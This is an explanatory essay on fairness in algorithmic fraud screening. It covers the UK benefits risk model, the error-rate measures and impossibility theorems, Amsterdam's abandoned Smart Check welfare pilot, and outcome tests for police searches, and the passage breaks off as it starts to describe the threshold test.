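# Fairness in deciding whom an AI system scrutinizes more closely

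## What it means to be checked more closely

Many government agencies and companies use statistical models to choose which people, claims or payments to examine more closely. A tax authority scores returns and audits some of those with the highest scores. A bank holds a few card payments out of many thousands, and an online platform sends some posts to a moderator and publishes the rest at once. The model's output determines who has to prove something, wait or answer questions before somebody else decides their case. An organisation can distribute this scrutiny unfairly even if every final decision is right.

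Here, a *check* is any closer look at a person, claim, payment or post that a system triggers before a decision: a request for proof, a delay, a manual review or an investigation. A *flag* is the output that triggers a check. A *compliant person* is someone whose claim, return, payment or post has nothing wrong with it.

### One claim, step by step

The British government has published enough about one system for readers to follow a claim through it. Universal Credit, run by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), is the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot pay their bills before the first payment arrives can ask for an advance, a loan of up to the estimated amount of that payment. DWP uses a machine learning model to look for fraud among these requests. DWP's official record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes most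 of the steps.

When a claimant asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system immediately sends the details of the claim to the model. The model returns a risk score, which is an estimate of the probability that the request is fraudulent. DWP trained the model on past requests and their outcomes, so the score depends on which characteristics of a claim tended to go with fraud. The record does not list these characteristics.

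The system flags a case only when its score is above a *threshold*. The record gives no value for this threshold, but there must be one, because the record describes the output as a probability and the task as sorting requests into high risk or not. Setting the threshold is a policy choice. A lower threshold means more checks, which catch more fraud but also include more compliant people.

If the claimant's score is below the threshold and no other fraud control flags the request, the system approves the advance automatically. If the score is above the threshold, the system refers the request to a DWP employee, and the model plays no further part. The employee does not see the score or know that a model made the referral. DWP also refers some requests that the model rated low risk, so that staff do not treat every referral as suspect. The employee reviews the available information (the check),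 determines whether something is wrong (the finding), and approves or declines the request (the decision). A refused claimant can appeal or ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end the underlying Universal Credit claim.

DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard" and says the model does no automated decision making. That is a fair description of how flagged requests are paid or refused, but not of how the scrutiny starts, because software refers the claimant for a check before any employee is involved. A careful reviewer can prevent a wrongful refusal, but the claimant is already waiting by the time the reviewer opens the case.

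In this system the wait is usually short. The department's fairness assessment for April 2024 to March 2025, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives a median delay of one day for requests that the model flagged and staff then approved, against no delay for requests that no control had flagged. (A median leaves open how long the slowest cases took.)

### Three forms of check

Other checks ask for much more than a day's patience, and they come in roughly three forms.

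*Verification* means asking people to prove their identity or something they have stated. For example, a banking app may ask for a photograph of the customer's passport. *Reverification of universal credit awards*, by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), describes an earlier round of retrospective checks on Universal Credit awards, in which the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) asked claimants for passports, driving licences or pictures of themselves holding their identity documents.

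*Friction* is extra steps, waiting or effort for someone whose case continues. An online shopper experiences friction when the bank holds a payment until they enter a code from their phone. The one-day delay to an advance is also friction.

*Investigation* means that someone looks into a person's affairs, as when a tax inspector works through a shopkeeper's bank records.

Some British councils use risk scores to decide how much evidence a benefit applicant must supply. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, applicants with low scores may be asked for copies of documents, while those with high scores may be asked for originals and get follow-up calls and home visits.

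The forms of checking can also be hard to tell apart. DWP can pick any existing Universal Credit claim for a review. According to the government's guidance page, *If your Universal Credit is reviewed*, claimants should expect a request for identity documents and bank statements, and a phone appointment. The agent reads through payments and transactions to see whether the claim is up to date. Benefit payments continue during the review unless the claimant fails to send the documents, misses the appointment or is found ineligible. DWP says these reviews are not fraud investigations, which is correct as the department uses the terms, but the difference may not be obvious to a claimant whose bank statements a stranger is reading.

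The choice of words affects what the public can find out. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals proved justified, and how the figures broke down by protected characteristic (traits such as age, race or disability that equality law covers). DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. That reply could be true even if a model sends requests for advances to staff for review, as long as a review does not count as an investigation.

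### The same payment, different treatment

Suppose two people apply for the same benefit on the same day. Both are entitled to it, fill in the form correctly, and end up with the right amount. The first gets the money on time. An AI system flags the second, who hands over three months of bank statements, explains a transfer from a relative, and waits eight weeks.

The final outcomes for these two people are the same. Both applications succeeded and both awards are accurate, so an appeal tribunal would have nothing to correct. If most people of one nationality had the first experience and most people of another had the second, the approval rates for the two groups would still be equal.

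The difference lies in the scrutiny, and seeing it requires a record of who was checked before the decision, on what grounds, and how heavily. People who are entitled to the money can be checked too. *Automated claimant reviews*, a guide from the benefits advice charity Turn2us, tells readers that being selected for a review does not mean they have done anything wrong.

A check can also benefit the person being checked. A Universal Credit review can show that the claimant should have been getting more, and the department may then pay the missing amount. Whether scrutiny is shared fairly therefore depends on the burden and results of the checks as well as their number.

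### Why organisations select at all

Welfare systems lose large sums to fraud and error. *Report on Accounts* (2026), from Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives the Department for Work and Pensions' estimate that it overpaid £9.9 billion in 2025–26, or 3.2% of benefit spending. For Universal Credit the share was 8.5%. About £6.8 billion was suspected fraud, £2.0 billion came from claimants' honest mistakes and £1.1 billion from officials' mistakes, so a problem with a claim does not always mean that the claimant cheated. Emergency programmes can have far higher rates of improper payment. *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud* (Weidinger, 2026) cites the US Department of Labor's admission that 36% of payments under the federal Pandemic Unemployment Assistance programme were improper.

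Checking also costs money. DWP planned to have 5,930 full-time review agents by March 2025 for its Universal Credit reviews alone. The head of the National Audit Office has concluded that getting fraud and error below 1% of spending is not feasible under the present benefits system. It would require either redesigning the system or much more intensive and expensive controls, which would affect how quickly the department can serve everyone else.

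An agency could avoid selection by checking everybody, as DWP once did for advances, when every claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment before being paid. It could also check people at random, which gives everyone the same chance of a check but wastes most of the effort. DWP estimates that its model is about three times as effective as a random sample at finding fraudulent requests. This is the best argument for risk scoring, and it is partly about protecting compliant people, since fewer of them have to be checked to catch the same amount of fraud. But the remaining checks can be concentrated on particular kinds of claimant, who could then complain of being singled out, which nobody could do when every claimant had to attend an appointment.

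The size of the overall loss is also a poor guide to what a particular model is worth. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to parliament, the department's most senior official, Schofield (2025), reports that the advances model directly saved less than £5 million over three years by flagging about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. Auditors had earlier found around 100,000 fraudulent advance claims in 18 months, worth £100–150 million. Schofield credits the fall since then to the whole set of controls, including the model.

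Companies and public agencies face the same pressures to different degrees. A payment firm loses money when it misses fraud and loses customers when it stops too many honest ones. A benefits office has less to lose from stopping honest claimants, because they cannot go to a competitor.

### How common this is in 2026

In October 2025 the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* counted one machine learning model in use at DWP and four more in development and testing. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the model in use scored around one million people in a single year.

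IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported in November 2026 that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, with staff still making all the decisions. According to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), agents completed 923,630 of these reviews in 2024–25, up from 24,180 two years before. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, present the first empirical study of the reviews, based on interviews with 22 claimants, and expect the scheme to reach millions.

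Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the US states of Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought AI tools that flag possible problems in food-aid cases. SNAP, the federal food-aid programme, serves roughly 36 million people. Its payment error rate, which counts underpayments as well as overpayments, was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. Most of the errors are unintentional. Under a new federal law, most states with error rates of 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves, which gives them a strong reason to check more.

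### Right and wrong flags

An AI system can make a mistake by flagging a claim or by failing to flag one. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 claims, 50 have something wrong with them. If the system flags 100 claims, including 15 of those 50, it wrongly flags 85 claims and misses 35 faulty ones.

| | Something is wrong | Nothing is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | Right flag (true positive): 15 | Wrong flag (false positive): 85 |
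| Not flagged | Missed case (false negative): 35 | Rightly left alone (true negative): 865 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group whose cases really have something wrong, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The *hit rate* is the share of flagged cases in which the check finds something wrong, here 15 in 100, or 15%. A claim like "three times better than random" needs care. It is true of the invented system, since 15% is three times 5%, but 85 of the 100 people the system flagged were compliant. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 35 missed cases and would almost certainly flag more compliant people.

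Real base rates are harder to get because an agency has to examine a random sample of cases, including those that look fine. DWP does this for its main benefits, although its *Background information and methodology note* points out that the results are estimates and do not measure proven fraud. The headline figures are also shares of spending, such as the 8.5% for Universal Credit, and the share of claims with an error could be quite different. For advances, Schofield concedes that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests.

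The finding in each case also comes from a person, who can be mistaken. In its fairness assessment, DWP counts a flag on an advance request as correct whenever an employee then refuses payment. A compliant claimant who fails to convince the employee would therefore be counted in the top left cell of the table, as a correct flag.

DWP publishes a hit rate for its reviews of existing Universal Credit claims, meaning the share that find something wrong. As the programme has grown, this rate has fallen from 32% in 2022–23 to 24% the next year and 20% in 2024–25. One would expect a fall if an agency reviewed the most suspicious cases first, but the department offers no explanation, and its way of selecting claims may have changed. The 20% includes people whom DWP had been paying too little. In the remaining reviews that year, about 736,000, agents recorded nothing wrong.

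## Counting the people who are checked without cause

The 736,000 reviews in which DWP's agents recorded nothing wrong are a total for all claimants, so the figure doesn't show whether groups such as migrants or disabled people had more than their share. Finding out requires a comparison between groups. Because groups differ in size and in how many of their claims are wrong, the number of pointless checks in each group also has to be divided by some measure of the group. Several measures are possible, and the choice can reverse the result of the comparison.

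### Four ways to divide

Each person in a group is rightly flagged (TP), wrongly flagged (FP), missed (FN) or rightly left alone (TN). The size of the group, N, is the sum of these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | The complaint it expresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / N | "You check people like us more often." |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | "Our honest claims get checked more often than other people's honest claims." |
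| False positive share | FP / N | "Our community carries more of the pointless checks." |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | FP / (TP + FP) | "When you suspect one of us, you are more often mistaken." |

Anyone can complain about the selection rate, including people whose claims were wrong. The false positive rate matters most to somebody about to submit an honest claim, because it is the chance that the claim will be checked anyway. The false discovery rate concerns only people who have already been flagged, and it measures how often those flags are wrong. The false positive share measures the burden of unwarranted checks on the whole group, so its divisor includes members whose claims were wrong.

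The mathematics below also uses the *true positive rate* (TPR), TP / (TP + FN), which is the share of wrong claims that the system catches. A gap in TPR between groups leads to the opposite complaint, that the agency goes easy on somebody else.

The measures also require different amounts of knowledge. An agency can calculate selection rates without learning who was compliant. It needs the findings on the cases it flagged to calculate the false discovery rate, and also the size of the group to calculate the false positive share. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's manual for its own developers, recommends considering the false positive share when little else is known about the cases. The false positive rate is harder to calculate because its divisor includes compliant people whom nobody checked. Without random checks, which DWP lacks for advances, any figure for it is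 partly guesswork.

(The names are a trap for anyone who goes on to the literature. Most authors call the hit rate the "positive predictive value". Amsterdam's handbook uses that name for the selection rate, which looks like a slip.)

### Equal hit rates, unequal chances

Suppose a benefits agency has 10,000 claimants in two groups. Group A has 8,000 members, and 4% of them have a wrong claim. Group B has 2,000 members, and 8% of them do. The system flags 600 people in A and 400 in B.

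| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong claims | 320 (4%) | 160 (8%) |
| Compliant people | 7,680 | 1,840 |
| Flagged | 600 | 400 |
| Flagged, something wrong (hits) | 180 | 120 |
| Flagged, nothing wrong | 420 | 280 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 30% |
| False discovery rate | 70% | 70% |
| Selection rate | 7.5% | 20% |
| False positive share | 5.25% | 14% |
| False positive rate | 5.5% | 15.2% |
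| True positive rate | 56% | 75% |

The agency has a reasonable defence, which is that checks on flagged people find something equally often in both groups, three times in ten. An honest claimant in B could accept that and still point out that honest people in B are nearly three times as likely to face a check as honest people in A. A journalist reading the same table could report, just as accurately, that most of the people checked for nothing belong to group A (420 against 280).

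B's higher base rate explains only part of this. B has twice A's share of wrong claims but 2.7 times its selection rate, because the system searches B more thoroughly. It catches three quarters of the wrong claims in B and little more than half of those in A. The equal hit rates do not show this difference. An agency can use hit rates to test for discrimination, though this has its own complications, but they do not measure what honest claimants go through.

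### Why the measures cannot all match

The agency generally can't adjust its system to make all the measures equal, for simple arithmetic reasons.

Start with the wrong claims. A group of N people with base rate p has p × N of them, and the system catches a share TPR, so the number of hits is

TP = TPR × p × N.

Among flagged people, a share FDR are mistakes and a share 1 − FDR are hits. For every hit there are therefore FDR / (1 − FDR) mistakes. At a false discovery rate of 70%, that is 2.33 people checked for nothing per hit. The number of wrong flags is

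FP = TPR × p × N × FDR / (1 − FDR).

The group has (1 − p) × N compliant people. Dividing the wrong flags by that number gives the false positive rate:

**FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR**

The identity is only arithmetic, so it holds whether the flags come from a neural network, a clerk's hunch or a coin toss. It gives 0.0417 × 2.33 × 0.5625, or 5.5%, for group A and 0.0870 × 2.33 × 0.75, or 15.2%, for group B.

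Now suppose the agency stops searching B harder, so that it catches 56% of wrong claims in both groups, and keeps the hit rate at 30%. In B it then flags 300 people and checks 210 of them for nothing, which is 11.4% of B's compliant claimants and still twice the figure for A. To get B down to 5.5% at the same hit rate, the agency would have to flag only about 144 people in B, and it would catch 43 of the 160 wrong claims, or 27%. Members of A could then complain that the agency catches twice as large a share of their wrong claims. The hit rate, the false positive rate and the true positive rate can all match only if the first factor, p / (1 − p), matches too, and it doesn't when base rates differ.

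*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives this identity in slightly different notation. It was published during a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial score of a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. Given those base rates, equally reliable ratings had to produce different error rates for the two races, so ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers.

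The same paper shows how to convert a gap in rates into a gap in burdens. If everyone who is flagged suffers the same penalty, the difference between two groups in the average penalty for honest people is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a check delays payment by eight weeks, the average delay for all honest claimants, including the many who aren't checked, is about 3 days in A and 8.5 days in B.

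The measures can match if the base rates are equal. They can also match if the system never flags a compliant person, because FDR and FPR are then zero for every group. A benefits agency with a 20% or 30% hit rate is far from meeting the second condition, since most of the people it flags are compliant.

*The impossibility of "fairness" (2017)* extends the result to selection rates. When base rates differ and the predictor is neither perfect nor trivial, equalising selection rates guarantees that the groups will differ in both their error rates and the reliability of their predictions. For example, if the agency flagged 10% of each group and kept a 30% hit rate in both, it would catch 75% of the wrong claims in A and 37.5% of those in B.

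Fairness conditions can also conflict when an agency uses scores instead of yes-or-no flags. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions. *Calibration within groups* means that a score of 0.2 goes with a 20% chance of something being wrong, in each group separately. The two balance conditions require the average score to be the same in both groups among compliant people, and also among people whose claims are wrong. The paper proves that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

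There is a short way to see why. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Write x for the average score of the compliant people and y for the average score of the rest. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y).

If scores are calibrated in both groups and wrong claims have the same average score in each, below 1, honest claimants must have a higher average score in the group with the higher base rate of wrong claims. For example, if wrong claims average 0.6, honest claimants average 0.017 at a base rate of 4% and 0.035 at 8%, though nothing they did caused the difference.

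Settling for near-equality doesn't help much either. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They add that the result applies equally to human decision-makers, so replacing the software with caseworkers would not avoid the problem.

### What it can cost to equalise one measure

An agency can still pick one measure and equalise it, but how it does so matters a good deal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* works through a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.50, the hit rates are fairly close, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the threshold for the 30% group to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, about level with the other group's. This change spares nobody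 in the 50% group a check, and it nearly triples the number of honest people under scrutiny in the 30% group. By the identity above, the 30% group's hit rate also drops to about 54%.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness (2018)* objects more generally that the false positive rate is a poor guide to how well a group is doing, because it can fall when only its divisor changes. Suppose another 1,000 honest people from group B apply for the benefit and none are checked. B's false positive rate falls from 15.2% to 9.9%, although the same 280 people still have to hand over their bank statements. (The false positive share also falls, from 14% to 9.3%.) The paper also shows that making predictions worse can sometimes lower a group's false positive rate. In its example of pretrial detention, the defendants detained after such a change are there through bad luck rather than because they are the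 riskiest.

The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He points out that talk of a "fairness tradeoff" assumes that both sides of the trade capture something important. If Long is right, much of the conflict described above matters less, since a clash between a good measure and a bad one is not a dilemma. But these objections count mainly against making equal rates the goal. The rate is still the chance that an honest person gets checked, which honest people have reason to want to know.

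### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to choose among these measures for a real system, and it kept unusually good records. Two accounts draw on them. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, analyses the model and its results. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the officials who built the system and the people who opposed it.

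In Amsterdam, caseworkers screen welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding wrongdoing, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

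Smart Check used 15 features of an application, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type designed to show how it arrives at a score. A score above 0.56 sent the application for further investigation, but nobody lost a benefit automatically. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for the system, *Researchworthiness*, says that after a flag, one employee checked whether the case deserved investigation, another investigated, and a third decided.

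The model's target was the label "investigation worthy", not proven fraud. The city admitted that staff could interpret this label subjectively. A "false positive" in the figures below is therefore an application that the model flagged but staff judged not to warrant further investigation, and the applicant may still have been dishonest.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which can carry old prejudices into a new system. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of beneficiaries, and this difference affects what a score means. Suppose that 7% of ordinary applications were really worth investigating, that half of the training cases were, and that applications of each kind otherwise looked the same in training as in ordinary use. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to a probability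 of about 9% that an ordinary application was worth investigating.

For the original model, Lighthouse Reports calculated all four measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The non-Dutch applicants are worse off on the first three measures, but the Dutch applicants are worse off on the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Someone could therefore cite the first three rows to argue that the model is biased against foreigners, or the last row to argue that it is too lenient with them.

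The disagreement comes from the groups' different base rates. By the identity, dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that was not worth investigating. Subtracting that share from one gives base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. These rates are far too high to be plausible for ordinary applicants, so the levels in the table (such as the 44% chance of a wrong flag) shouldn't be read as what a typical applicant in Amsterdam would have faced. Part of the gap between the base rates may also be an artefact, if caseworkers had been quicker to label foreigners' applications suspicious.

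### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam chose the false positive share. The city started from the harm that an investigation does to someone who gave no cause for one, and wanted to spread that harm evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with the efficiency of the model's predictions. Its handbook also advises developers to look at wrong flags when an intervention hurts people, and to divide by the size of the group if they are concerned with everyone in it, whatever the actual outcome.

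This is a sensible choice for a city that learns the truth mainly about the cases it flags. But the false positive share divides wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people who are not compliant. If two groups have equal shares, compliant people are therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged in the group with the higher base rate. If the city had equalised the share at 15% in the sample above, it would have wrongly flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. The choice between the two measures would have mattered far less in daily use than it did in Amsterdam's test data. With more realistic base rates of 4% and 8%, as in groups A and B, an equal share of 7% means false positive rates of 7.3% and 7.6%.

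In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop the experiment. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate. Comparing groups can't answer this objection, because their false positive shares can be equal no matter how many people are checked without cause. After hearing the council, the city dropped some variables, including age, but continued the experiment.

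### Reweighting the data

The first model failed by the city's chosen measure. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also tested its own caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

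Leaving nationality out of the 15 features had not been enough, because other features can carry information about it. The developers therefore reweighted the training data. Among the cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the cases not worth investigating, they did the opposite. This weakened the correlation between having a non-Western nationality and being worth investigating, so the features that stand in for nationality add less to the score. The developers did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

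On the test data, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not been examining. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that data balanced for migrants as a whole could still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes.

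When base rates differ, the theorems show that the measures cannot all be equal at once, but not that every improvement on one must make another worse. A model that made fewer mistakes could narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the theorems when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed and compares them to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one bias always increases another. Amsterdam's reweighting did involve a trade-off, but that result applies to this particular model and doesn't follow from the theorems.

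### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. City sources say the pilot began in April, while Lighthouse Reports says the model screened all incoming applications from June to August.

The bias came back in the other direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. The model also sent more people to investigators than before, though it was meant to send fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The likely cause of the extra flags is that the threshold was too low, as Lighthouse Reports concludes. This would be expected of a model trained on data in which more than half the cases were suspicious, and raising the threshold would have been an easy fix.

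The reversal is harder to explain. Overcorrection is an obvious possible explanation, since the city had deliberately made the model less likely to flag non-Western applicants. But the gap between men and women also reversed, and the developers had not reweighted the data by gender. Another possibility is that the staff who judged which flags were mistaken skewed the results. The groups with more wrong flags in the pilot, women and Dutch nationals, were also the ones caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often before. If staff were readier to confirm a suspicion about a foreigner than one about a Dutch citizen, the model would appear to make fewer mistakes about foreigners, regardless of its actual error rate.

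Chance could also explain the gap. Suppose that 800 of the applicants were men and 800 were women, and that 10% of the men were wrongly flagged. If the rate for women was 22% higher, 12.2% of them were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, random variation would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If wrong flags were more common, the same relative gap would be harder to attribute to chance, so this is a reason for caution, not a refutation.

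The City of Amsterdam judged the model less harshly than the journalists did. The city's evaluation at the end of 2023 found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Calling the bias analysis inconclusive is fair for a sample of this size, but the claim about performance is more doubtful. Lighthouse Reports based its contrary finding on pilot results that the city had computed and handed over, and it published the data and code. The Lighthouse analysis has a weakness too, because the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran them. And once the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, there were no human judgements on the same applications to compare it with.

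The pilot is therefore good evidence that a correction that balances one measure on historical data may not still balance it on new applicants. It provides weak evidence about why the correction failed, and it doesn't show whether a fair model was possible. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing and refinement to find out.

### The end of the project

Paul de Koning said the problem was that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician responsible, was not willing to defend the model given that uncertainty.

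Published accounts disagree about when Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, but the decision dates from November 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in the fall of 2024, which looks like a mistake. The same newsroom's technical account gives late November 2023, and the Pulitzer Center story has Groot Wassink telling the council that month, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The City of Amsterdam also dates the decision to November 2023 and adds that council members agreed to it on 17 April. That must mean April 2024, since the evaluation they had been discussing was only finished at the end of 2023.

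The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers, along with the bias against women and Dutch nationals that the city's own test had found. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, calls this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

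## Equal evidence for equal suspicion

Amsterdam tried to spread wrong flags evenly across groups. Many economists and statisticians instead consider an agency fair if it requires the same strength of evidence before checking each person. On this view, an agency could fairly check everyone whose claim is at least, say, 10% likely to be wrong, and no one else, even if wrong flags fall unevenly across groups.

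### The argument for a single threshold

A check takes up an official's time and burdens the person checked, so it needs a reason, and the obvious one is the chance of finding something. Suppose that a review costs £50 and that each wrong claim it uncovers saves £500. Reviews then pay for themselves when the chance of an error is above 10%, whatever the claimant's nationality. An agency that reviews foreigners once the chance reaches 5% loses money on the extra reviews, and it puts honest foreigners through checks on evidence it would consider too weak for a citizen.

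The argument is that the chance of finding something is what justifies a check, and that the required chance should not depend on a person's group, so the same threshold should apply to everyone.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, distinguish *taste-based discrimination*, which holds one group to a different threshold, from *statistical discrimination*, which uses group membership to estimate risk. A single threshold rules out only the first, because an agency could count nationality as evidence, give foreigners higher scores for that reason, and still apply the same threshold to everybody.

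### Becker's outcome test

Most research on double standards concerns how American police decide which drivers to search after a traffic stop. Officers don't write down their thresholds, so researchers have to infer them. Comparing search rates, known as the *benchmark test*, is not enough. If officers search black drivers more often, they may be using a lower threshold or seeing stronger evidence, and researchers rarely know everything the officers saw.

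In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed a way around this, the *outcome test*, which compares how often decisions succeed. For example, if a lender's black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the lender is probably demanding more of black applicants. For checks, the warning sign is instead a lower hit rate. If officers find contraband, such as drugs or weapons, in 30% of their searches of white drivers and 20% of their searches of black drivers, they seem to be searching black drivers on weaker evidence.

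But a hit rate is an average over everyone searched, whereas a threshold concerns the borderline case. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, describe a model in which the two are equal. Drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of a search, and officers weigh the benefit of a find against the burden of searching. If one group carries more, officers search it more, and its members respond by carrying less. This continues until everyone whom officers search, in any group, has the same chance of carrying contraband, which makes the average equal to the threshold.

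Knowles and colleagues applied the test to searches in Maryland, where police were much more likely to search black motorists than white ones. Guilt rates were equal among the black and white motorists searched, so the economists concluded that the data were consistent with no prejudice against black motorists (recounted in Dharmapala and Ross, 2003).

That conclusion depends on drivers behaving as the model predicts. The criminologists Robin Engel and Rob Tillyer objected that drivers would have to be rational and know exactly how likely a search was. Persico and Todd, in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, had already argued that the test also works when officers differ in their prejudices and motorists differ in what they gain from crime. This makes the model more realistic, but it still depends on people adjusting their behaviour to the chance of a search.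 That assumption fits benefit claims badly, because claimants generally don't know their risk scores and people who make honest mistakes aren't weighing the odds of a review.

### Why hit rates can mislead

The legal scholar Ian Ayres set out the main objection to the outcome test, the problem of *infra-marginality*, in 2002. Officers search some people who are far above the threshold, and including them in the hit rate means that it doesn't measure where the threshold is. Average hit rates can therefore differ between groups that face the same threshold, or be the same for groups that face different ones.

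Simoiu and colleagues give a simple example. Some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the others have a 75% chance. Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can easily tell the types apart, and they search everyone above 10%, whatever their race. They find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and on 50% of the black drivers. The outcome test would then indicate discrimination against black drivers, although the officers applied one rule to all. (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States*, put the lower chance at 5% for both races. That changes nothing, because 5% is also below the threshold.)

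The example also shows how the test can miss a double standard. Suppose the officers secretly used a threshold of 45% for white drivers and 5% for black drivers. They would search the same people and get the same hit rates.

Software can produce the same puzzle. Amsterdam's model used the same cut-off, 0.56, for every applicant. Yet in the city's test data, about 67% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants were right according to the staff's labels, compared with 60% of its flags on Dutch applicants. Under the outcome test, that gap would suggest that the model used a lower cut-off for Dutch applicants.

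Comparing search rates as well as hit rates doesn't always reveal who is being discriminated against. Simoiu and colleagues construct two imaginary situations with the same search and hit rates but discrimination in opposite directions.

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search rate | 71% | 64% |
| Hit rate | 39% | 44% |
| Threshold in the first situation | 30% | 35% |
| Threshold in the second situation | 30% | 25% |

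In the second situation, officers can tell innocent and guilty blue drivers apart more easily. They rule out more of the innocent ones, which lowers the search rate, and are surer about the guilty ones, which raises the hit rate. Blue drivers therefore look well treated although they face the lower threshold. This could easily happen in practice. For example, innocent people who expect discrimination may become nervous when an officer approaches, which makes them harder to tell apart from guilty people.

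### How the threshold test works

Simoiu and colleagues responded with the *threshold test*, which estimates the thresholds themselves. For each stop, researchers observe the driver's race, the police department, whether officers searched, and whether they found contraband. They assume that these data arose in three steps:

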